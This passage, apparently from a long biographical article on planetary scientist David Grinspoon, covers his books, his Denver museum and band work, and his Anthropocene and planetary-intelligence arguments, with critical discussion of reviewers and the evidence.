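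The main objection to the hypothesis is that astrobiologists know of only one biosphere. The cell biologist Athena Andreadis pointed out in *Book Review* that they therefore cannot tell which features of life are universal and which are peculiar to Earth. This applies to life's control over its planet as much as to carbon, water and DNA. Selection bias is another problem, because intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve and so will find themselves on a planet where life has lasted that long, even if it almost never does. Earth's history would look the same even if small, struggling populations were common elsewhere. Comparing Earth with Venus and Mars cannot settle the question until someone finds out whether either was ever inhabited. For now, the hypothesis is a reason to search more widely, but it is a poor basis for ruling places out.

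In *Rare Earth*, Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued that complex life depends on an unusual combination of conditions. Grinspoon made the good point that life had helped to create some of those conditions. For instance, the ozone that protects the land from ultraviolet light comes from oxygen that organisms produced. Anyone who treats such conditions as luck that preceded life will overestimate how lucky Earth has been. Grinspoon's reply still assumes that life elsewhere would tend to improve its planet, which Earth alone cannot establish.

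*Lonely Planets* won the 2004 PEN Center USA Literary Award for Research Nonfiction. Grinspoon's website reprints many reviews of the book, some of them critical, as *Reviews of Lonely Planets*. The reviewer for *Science* called it "a masterful synthesis" but faulted Grinspoon for warning readers not to assume they know how aliens would behave and then dismissing popular UFO stories largely because they resemble B-movies. A critic at the website Tech Central Station found the same inconsistency in his belief that advanced aliens are probably wise and benevolent. Frank Drake, the radio astronomer who devised the best-known equation for estimating the number of civilizations in the galaxy, praised the book's balance but was puzzled by its long section on UFOs.

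Andreadis thought the book very good but careless in places, and objected that it treats both SETI and belief in UFOs as matters of faith. She accepted that Earth is an integrated system, but called the idea of humanity as its brain "bad metaphor and worse science". She and Thomas Boutell, who reviewed the book for Slashdot, noticed that Grinspoon never properly explains RNA, although he presents it as a likely forerunner of DNA.

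### Chasing New Horizons

Grinspoon's fourth book is a history of New Horizons, the spacecraft that left Earth in January 2006 and flew past Pluto on July 14, 2015. Stern, the mission's principal investigator, or scientific leader, had been trying to send a spacecraft there since 1989. Grinspoon was an old friend of several team members and helped with public outreach for the flyby, but in WTTW's *‘Chasing New Horizons’ the Untold Drama Behind Pluto Mission* (2018) he described himself as only "peripherally involved" and mainly a storyteller.

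In *What's It Take to Get to Pluto?*, Grinspoon told Stierwalt how he and Stern divided the work. They talked every Saturday for about a year and a half. Grinspoon wrote first drafts from these conversations, then the two rewrote the drafts together and added many passages in Stern's own words. Grinspoon also interviewed other participants, including scientists and engineers on the team. He particularly enjoyed talking to people such as Leslie Young, who planned how the instruments would take turns during the flyby.

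This way of working probably explains why the book is in the third person, with Stern appearing as "Alan". An outside narrator can describe events that Stern didn't witness and explain things he would take for granted. For example, Grinspoon explains why the spacecraft hibernated on the way to Pluto by asking readers to imagine buying a television in 2006 that has to work in 2015. They would do better to switch it off and check it occasionally. Because it hibernated, New Horizons reached Pluto with only three and a half years of wear on its main systems.

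Almost half the book is about getting the mission approved. Stern told Science News, in *Getting NASA’s Pluto mission off the ground took blood, sweat and years*, that this was fitting because the struggle took about half of the 26 years between the first plans and the flyby. NASA dropped several earlier designs. In 2001 Stern had to choose between two partners for a new proposal: JPL, which had a long record of planetary missions, and the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which promised stronger support. He chose the Maryland laboratory, and their proposal won. Within months the administration tried to cancel the mission, but Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland prevented the cancellation.

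*We've Lost Contact* (Stern and Grinspoon, 2018), the opening chapter, is a good example of the method. It begins on July 4, 2015, ten days before the flyby, when Stern gets a call saying that controllers have lost the spacecraft's signal. As he drives to mission control, he thinks of Mars Observer, which fell silent for good three days before reaching Mars. When he arrives, Alice Bowman, who runs mission operations, and her team already suspect that the main computer overloaded while doing several demanding jobs at once. If so, it would have restarted or switched to its backup, and a signal should arrive within an hour and a half. If none came, they would have no explanation and might have lost the spacecraft. The signal returned after an hour and 16 minutes.

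The authors work the technical background into the scene. They describe the three antenna stations, in California, Spain and Australia, that keep distant spacecraft in view as the Earth turns. They also explain why the team had much less than ten days to recover. Pluto takes 6.4 days to rotate, so some of its surface would face the spacecraft for the last time well before the closest approach. The team had three days to reload and test files it had been sending since December, a job that would normally take weeks. The chapter ends with this work unfinished, and the story goes back to the beginning.

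Much of the tension comes from keeping the reader in the room with Stern. Radio signals from New Horizons took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so the spacecraft had recovered some three hours before anyone on Earth knew it was in trouble. Grinspoon and Stern mention the delay but tell the story in the order the team lived through it. IGC Publishing's *Chasing New Horizons Review* (2022) found the attempts at suspense "a little silly", since every reader knows the spacecraft reached Pluto.

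The scene also shows how Stern's involvement both helped and hurt the book. Only he could supply his thoughts during the drive, but nobody else can check them. Events that other people witnessed are easier to verify. For instance, Behind the Black's *New Horizons temporarily loses contact with Earth* put the silence at an hour and 21 minutes, which differs only trivially from the book's account.

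The book's account of the mission's rivals raises a more serious problem. Preston (2019), in *Pathway to Pluto*, wrote that Grinspoon's "obviously biased view" makes Stern a hero and JPL's staff the villains. Preston, who works on space missions herself, still recommended the book highly, partly because it made funding disputes exciting. Other reviewers were less troubled. The Space Review's critic, in *Chasing New Horizons*, praised the book without complaining of bias, despite having helped as a student to build a model of one of JPL's competing designs. Bortz, in *Book Review*, thought nobody was better placed to be Stern's co-author than a friend who was also a planetary scientist.

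Grinspoon's friendship with Stern got him a year and a half of weekly interviews, and his expertise helped him ask good questions. But Stern also helped rewrite the drafts, so he influenced how the book portrays both him and his opponents. The book is an excellent source on how Stern's team planned, argued and coped with emergencies, but it gives only one side's account of why JPL and NASA officials acted as they did.

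### The museum, the band and broadcasting

Grinspoon became a curator in Denver in 2006 and held the post for several years. *When life went global* still listed him as curator in July 2014, and by the end of 2016 he was at the Planetary Science Institute. He joked to Funky Science that the job consisted of maintaining alien corpses. In practice, he gave lectures, presented planetarium shows, helped with exhibits and continued his research, including work with a NASA team on Titan's organic chemistry.

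Grinspoon also formed a band with other musicians, the House Band of the Universe, to play live for "Life Out There", a planetarium show about extraterrestrial life. He describes the band's style as "groove-based jazzy spacey afro pop". In 2012 NASA paid for a limited national tour. Grinspoon had taken up the guitar as a boy, played in reggae bands as a graduate student in Arizona, and joined a band in Zimbabwe after finishing his doctorate.

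For 15 years Grinspoon wrote "Cosmic Relief", a column in the astronomy magazine *Sky & Telescope*. He has often appeared on StarTalk, the podcast of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and hosted episodes of its spinoff, StarTalk All Stars. StarTalk's *About Dr. David Grinspoon, PhD* lists episodes on Venus, meteorites, climate change and how to detect alien technology. He has also appeared on stage with Tyson, the science presenter Bill Nye and the comedian Sarah Silverman.

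The American Astronomical Society gave him its Carl Sagan Medal in 2006 for excellence in communicating planetary science to the public. Sagan was his childhood mentor, and several reviewers of *Lonely Planets* had already compared the two. He had published only two of his four popular books by then, and had just started at the museum.

Grinspoon prefers films in which the science drives the plot. He told Trenner that producers usually hire a scientific adviser when the story is nearly finished, to supply jargon that makes it more believable. He said advisers learn to accept that the story comes first, even if its premise is foolish and leaves the audience with misconceptions. His favorite example of a plot driven by science is *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he also admires *Contact*, *The Andromeda Strain*, *Blade Runner* and *Gattaca*. He does not seem to want strict realism, since *Blade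 Runner* has artificial humans and flying cars. He thinks the filmmakers started with a scientific idea and built a story around its wildest implications.

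## How did he come to write about the Anthropocene, and what does he argue?

The Anthropocene is the proposed name for the time in which human activity has become a geological force on Earth. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the idea in 2000. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) write in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* that people have altered more than half of the planet's land surface and move about 8 million metric tons of phosphorus a year, compared with a natural flow of 1.1 million.

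Grinspoon came to the Anthropocene through his work on the climates of other planets. In the Pitt Chronicle's *Q&A with Astrobiologist and Planetary Scientist, David Grinspoon*, he explained that his research seeks general principles for how habitable conditions arise and how planets lose them. Those principles have to cover every large influence on a planet, and humans are now one of those influences on Earth. In 2012 he told Steinhauer, in *Inquiring Minds*, that he wanted to know how the "human phenomenon" looks from an interplanetary perspective. He recalled in NASA's *The Anthropocene* (2013) that as a boy reading science fiction he had wondered about humanity's role in Earth's far future, and that thinking about aliens also led him to ask how long a civilization can last.

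According to The Space Review's *Earth in Human Hands*, models of dust storms on Mars helped researchers work out how an asteroid could have killed the dinosaurs and how a nuclear war could chill the Earth. Grinspoon's mentor, Sagan, and his postdoctoral supervisor, James Pollack, were two of the five scientists who published the "nuclear winter" calculation in 1983. Grinspoon's thesis dealt with the same physics of dust and sunlight.

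### A year at the Library of Congress

Grinspoon researched his book on the Anthropocene as the first holder of the Blumberg Chair. NASA and the Library of Congress created the post in 2011 and named it for Baruch Blumberg, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hepatitis B virus and was the founding director of NASA's Astrobiology Institute. They chose Grinspoon through an international competition (Boldt, 2012, *NASA and Library of Congress Select First Astrobiology Chair*). The University of Colorado's *Grinspoon tapped for prestigious post at Library of Congress* reported that he proposed a book about the Anthropocene, a series of workshops and a public panel discussion in his application.

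He was in residence from November 1, 2012 to October 31, 2013. He read Sagan's papers. A science librarian, Peg Clifton, also found him English translations of philosophical works by the Soviet rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had written about how people might evolve and leave the Earth. Everyone else Grinspoon had asked said these works existed only in Russian. He also met Lamar Smith, the chairman of the House science committee. He told Steinhauer (2013), in another *Inquiring Minds* article, that he was working on "a perspective, not policy", which made such conversations easier. The book that followed recommends no particular technical remedy for climate change.

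On September 12, 2013, he moderated a daylong public symposium on how long human civilization might last. The program on his website, *Symposium on the Longevity of Human Civilization* (2013), lists ten panelists in three sessions on what people should choose to save, how writers and scientists imagine the future, and whether humanity can live with its own technology.

The panelists disagreed about what "nature" means. Odile Madden, a materials scientist at the Smithsonian, objected to treating it as a pristine realm that people can only pollute. Rick Potts, who directs the Smithsonian's Human Origins Program, said that North American environmentalists promote wilderness while those in Germany and India have other priorities. According to Mullen's *The Longevity of Human Civilizations* (2013), the panelists agreed that nobody could keep the world as it is, but the discussion revealed no global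 "we" able to decide what should change.

They also disagreed about the danger from climate change. The atmospheric scientist Ken Caldeira thought an earthquake or a virus was more likely to kill people than climate change, though he said coral reefs were in big trouble. Potts expected humanity to cope even if a one-meter rise in sea level displaced a tenth of the population. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson considered climate the real threat and the alternatives much more hypothetical. These remarks come from the Washington Free Beacon's *Time Enough At Last*, a mocking article that described the panelists as unanimous that humans would survive. But Robinson told the audience that the choice was "either utopia or catastrophe", and that survival would require fairer economic systems.

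They also disagreed about artificial intelligence. Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for alien signals, predicted that engineers would soon build a machine with the abilities of a human brain. Robinson doubted that people would ever merge with such machines, because nobody understands consciousness. Grinspoon called global warming the most imminent threat, but concluded that nine billion people could not live well without advanced technology.

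### The argument of *Earth in Human Hands*

Grinspoon begins the book with other planets and with Earth's distant past, because he wants readers to see that living things have transformed the planet before. He then asks what is different this time. His answer depends on a classification that he had been developing since at least December 2013, when he gave a lecture on the "taxonomy of planetary catastrophes", advertised in NASA's *Astrobiology and the Anthropocene Epoch* (2013). He distinguishes four kinds of planetary change, which he also described in a talk covered by Seattle Astronomy's *Grinspoon* (2017):

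1. **Random change** needs no living thing to cause it. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are his examples.
2. **Biological change** is a side effect of organisms that cannot know what they are doing. About 2.5 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began flooding the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most species then alive. The oxygen also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm. Earth froze over until volcanoes had released enough carbon dioxide to thaw it.
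3. **Inadvertent change** is a side effect of technology. People burned coal and oil for energy, and warmed the climate by accident.
4. **Intentional change** is deliberate. When scientists found that chlorine from refrigerants and aerosol sprays was destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals. The ozone layer is recovering, though in 2017 Grinspoon expected that to take about another 50 years.

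The line between the last two kinds is not entirely clear. More than half of all the carbon dioxide that people have released from fossil fuels has been released since 1990, when governments already had good scientific warnings. People did not intend to warm the planet, but they could no longer say they didn't know about the risk.

Grinspoon thinks the central problem is that humans have "global influence without global control", a phrase he used in the Long Now Foundation's *Earth in Human Hands* (2017). He blames habits formed in the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age. For most of that time the world was effectively infinite, so people could cut down a forest and move to the next one. He compares the present to waking up at the wheel of a moving truck without knowing how to drive. He told Holland (2018), in *Planetary Stewardship in the Anthropocene*, that climate change is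 a "twisted gift" because it is the first problem from which people have learned that they need self-control on the same scale as their influence.

Grinspoon next argues that people can learn this. He says our ancestors survived climate disasters by finding new ways to cooperate, citing a population crash about 75,000 years ago, probably after a volcanic eruption. This example is weak support, because in 2018 archaeologists reported that people on the South African coast had thrived through that eruption, of Toba in Indonesia. The ozone treaty is much better evidence, since it dealt with a global problem and its results are measurable. But ozone was an easier problem, because a few companies made the chemicals and soon had substitutes, whereas nearly everyone uses fossil fuels. Grinspoon accepts that global warming will be harder to fix in some ways.

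He calls his goal "Terra Sapiens", or "Wise Earth". In *We're at the controls on planet Earth, but we're not in control* (2016), a book extract published in The Washington Post, he defines it as a future in which people use technology to improve the survival prospects of all life, not only their own. His Scientific American essay, *Can Humans Outsmart Extinction?* (2016), describes this as very long-term work. The task for this century is to stabilize the population and build energy and farming systems that do not wreck natural ones. Defenses against asteroids and comets come over the following centuries. Within tens of thousands of years people would have to prevent the next ice age, and in the very distant future they might shade the Earth or move it away from a brightening Sun.

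Grinspoon thinks "epoch" would be too small a unit for the Anthropocene if humans lasted long enough. Geologists divide Earth's history into four eons, the Hadean, Archean, Proterozoic and Phanerozoic, and he connects the start of each of the last three with a major change in life. He proposes that a fifth, the "Sapiezoic", may be beginning, in which thought becomes part of how the planet works. The Sapiezoic is an aspiration for now, because it would qualify as an eon only if it continued for hundreds of millions of years.

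### Why other civilizations matter

Part of the book returns to SETI, which Grinspoon had discussed in *Lonely Planets*. He told his Seattle audience that the mathematics of SETI comes down to longevity. In its simplest form:

N = R × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy at any time, R is the number that appear each year, and L is how long they last on average. If one appears every thousand years and each lasts 200 years, N is 0.2, and most of the time the galaxy has no detectable civilizations.

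Grinspoon suggested to Tillman, in the Space.com interview *Earth in Human Hands*, that civilizations may divide into those that destroy themselves early and those that learn to manage their planets and survive for a very long time. If only 1 percent learn this and they last 100 million years, the average lifetime rises to about a million years, and N to about a thousand. Almost any civilization that astronomers detected would then be old, and its existence would prove that somebody had survived the stage humans are in now.

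Silence is much harder to interpret. It could mean that civilizations seldom arise or seldom last. Grinspoon also suggests that they may be common but hard to notice, because wise ones give up endless growth and their technology becomes difficult to distinguish from nature. Yet he told Tillman that astronomers might recognize planets whose inhabitants had deliberately stabilized the climate. A civilization would be harder to recognize the more it blended into its planet, so a failed search would reveal little about humanity's prospects.

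### Objections

Some critics think talk of managing a planet encourages overconfidence. In 2015 the philosopher Clive Hamilton attacked the idea of a "good Anthropocene", a phrase Grinspoon also uses, as a way to explain away planetary damage as a stage towards a better world. Grinspoon partly shares this worry. He wrote that people are "at the controls" but "not in control", and should think of themselves as apprentices who stop doing harm, take steps they know are safe, and study the Earth before trying anything bigger. He told Tillman that he opposes spraying material into the stratosphere to dim the Sun, because nobody understands the climate well enough.

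His caution answers the charge of recklessness in the near term, but his distant goals are harder to defend. Governments saved the ozone layer by stopping emissions and letting natural chemistry repair the damage, which supports restraint but is little evidence that people could prevent an ice age. Preventing one would require institutions that could keep adjusting the climate for thousands of years. Asteroid defense is a more convincing case for active intervention. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

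Better engineering also doesn't settle what the managers should want. Grinspoon admits he cannot say what the right temperature, human population or rate of extinction would be. Preventing every extinction would interfere massively with evolution, but allowing some would mean deciding which species to let die out. He has no objection to eradicating smallpox, but is less sure about mosquitoes, which some birds eat.

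Another objection is that the word "humanity" hides unequal responsibility. Rich countries have burned most of the fossil fuels, while poorer ones are more vulnerable to the effects. The literary scholar Rob Nixon, in *The Anthropocene*, asks what the geological record will reveal about "the unequal weight of human communities". Grinspoon told Holland that the criticism was valid, but that people still have to address some of the damage as a species, so they need both perspectives.

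That is a reasonable answer, though his favorite metaphors make it easy to forget. The truck metaphor implies a single driver, but people differ greatly in how much control they have. The Montreal Protocol is a more useful example because it achieved a global result by treating countries differently. It gave developing countries extra time to comply and later a fund to help them.

Geologists have declined to make the Anthropocene official. In March 2024 the subcommission responsible for the most recent part of the geological time scale voted 12 to 4 against recognizing it as an epoch. The International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result, although the subcommission's chair disputed how the vote was conducted. The proposal would have started the epoch in 1952, with nuclear-test plutonium in the mud of a Canadian lake as the marker. Opponents objected that this excluded thousands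 of years of farming and the start of industry. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", the looser term geologists use for the rise of oxygen.

The vote barely weakens Grinspoon's main argument, which depends on whether people are changing the planet, not on where geologists draw a boundary. He wrote in 2016 that he was less interested in when the Anthropocene began than in how it would end. Calling the Anthropocene an "event" even suits his comparison with cyanobacteria. The vote weakens the case for his Sapiezoic eon more, because geologists who won't recognize a new epoch have even less reason to recognize a new eon.

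### Can a planet be intelligent?

In 2022 Grinspoon developed these ideas with the astrophysicist Adam Frank and the astrobiologist Sara Walker. They define planetary intelligence as "the acquisition and application of collective knowledge operating at a planetary scale", and add that this knowledge must be integrated into the workings of the planet's connected systems, such as its air, oceans and life. The idea extends the Gaia hypothesis and Grinspoon's Living Worlds hypothesis from life to thought. It also draws on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who used "noosphere" for the influence of collective mental activity on the Earth.

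Frank and colleagues describe four stages, each of which might look different to a distant astronomer:

| Stage | Example | What happens | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Earth in the Archean eon | Life has too little influence to help regulate the planet | Close to chemical equilibrium, perhaps mostly carbon dioxide |
| Mature biosphere | Earth after the Proterozoic eon | Life and the planet strongly affect each other, which may stabilize conditions | Far from equilibrium, perhaps rich in oxygen |
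| Immature technosphere | Earth now | Technology changes the planet without regard to the civilization's own health | New pollutants such as ozone-destroying chemicals, and altered carbon dioxide and methane |
| Mature technosphere | None known | A civilization deliberately keeps itself and its biosphere stable | Gases adjusted to keep conditions stable |

The technosphere is the combined activity of technology across a planet. Frank and colleagues think Earth's technosphere already has several features of planetary intelligence, including worldwide networks that carry meaningful information, but that it doesn't maintain itself. A living cell continually rebuilds the parts it needs to stay alive, whereas industrial civilization is damaging the climate it depends on. They therefore rate Earth today as less intelligent, in their sense, than it was before humans, when it had a mature biosphere.

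They illustrate the instability with a ratio from a 2021 climate model:

γ = S P N / (B ΔT)

S is the warming caused by a given amount of carbon dioxide, P is each person's yearly emissions, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the warming the civilization can tolerate. A population of size N would warm the planet by SPN a year, so it would reach the tolerable limit in ΔT/(SPN) years. The population grows over roughly 1/B years. If growth takes 100 years and the warming takes 50, γ is 2.

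When γ is above 1, the civilization pushes the climate past its limit within a few generations and the population falls. In one run that started with Earth's conditions in 1850, the crisis began around the year 2800, and the population halved within three centuries. The date shows that the model is not a forecast, but it is useful for identifying what would help, such as cutting emissions per person, which lowers γ directly.

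In a mature technosphere, knowledge of the technosphere's effects would also have to change its behavior. Frank and colleagues suggest in passing that artificial intelligence might mediate this feedback. They do not think the feedback requires a world government, and argue that even a benevolent dictator would not count, because the control would be local. They acknowledge that choices good for a group may not suit its members, and ask for whom a civilization should be sustainable.

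The proposal is difficult to test. The University of Rochester called the paper a self-described "thought experiment", and Frank called it "speculative" in an interview with WPR. Frank and colleagues list five properties that an intelligent planet should have, but give no way to measure them on a real one. A living planet and a dead one might have the same amount of oxygen, for example, but they argue that only the living planet can use a change in oxygen as a signal and respond to it. Researchers could simulate the effects of scrambling such a signal, but they cannot do the experiment on a planet.

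The wider field has not solved this problem either. In *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, DeMarines (2026) found no agreed measure of intelligence as a physical phenomenon. At that year's main astrobiology conference, 23 sessions dealt with signs of life and none with the study of intelligence.

Frank and colleagues predict that if planetary intelligence is necessary for a long-lived civilization, most of the civilizations that astronomers detect should have it. This reasoning could be circular. Grinspoon told Tillman that the ability to endure is a good definition of intelligence, and by that definition every old civilization counts as intelligent. A real test would need evidence of deliberate regulation that did not depend on the civilization's age, such as an atmosphere that stayed stable when known natural processes should have changed it.

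Grinspoon has continued to present the idea to general audiences. SXSW London scheduled him for a half-hour talk on June 3, *Can a Planet be Intelligent?* (2026), about whether humanity might become the first civilization to manage a planet consciously. By the definition he and his co-authors proposed in 2022, humanity has begun to do this by protecting the ozone layer.
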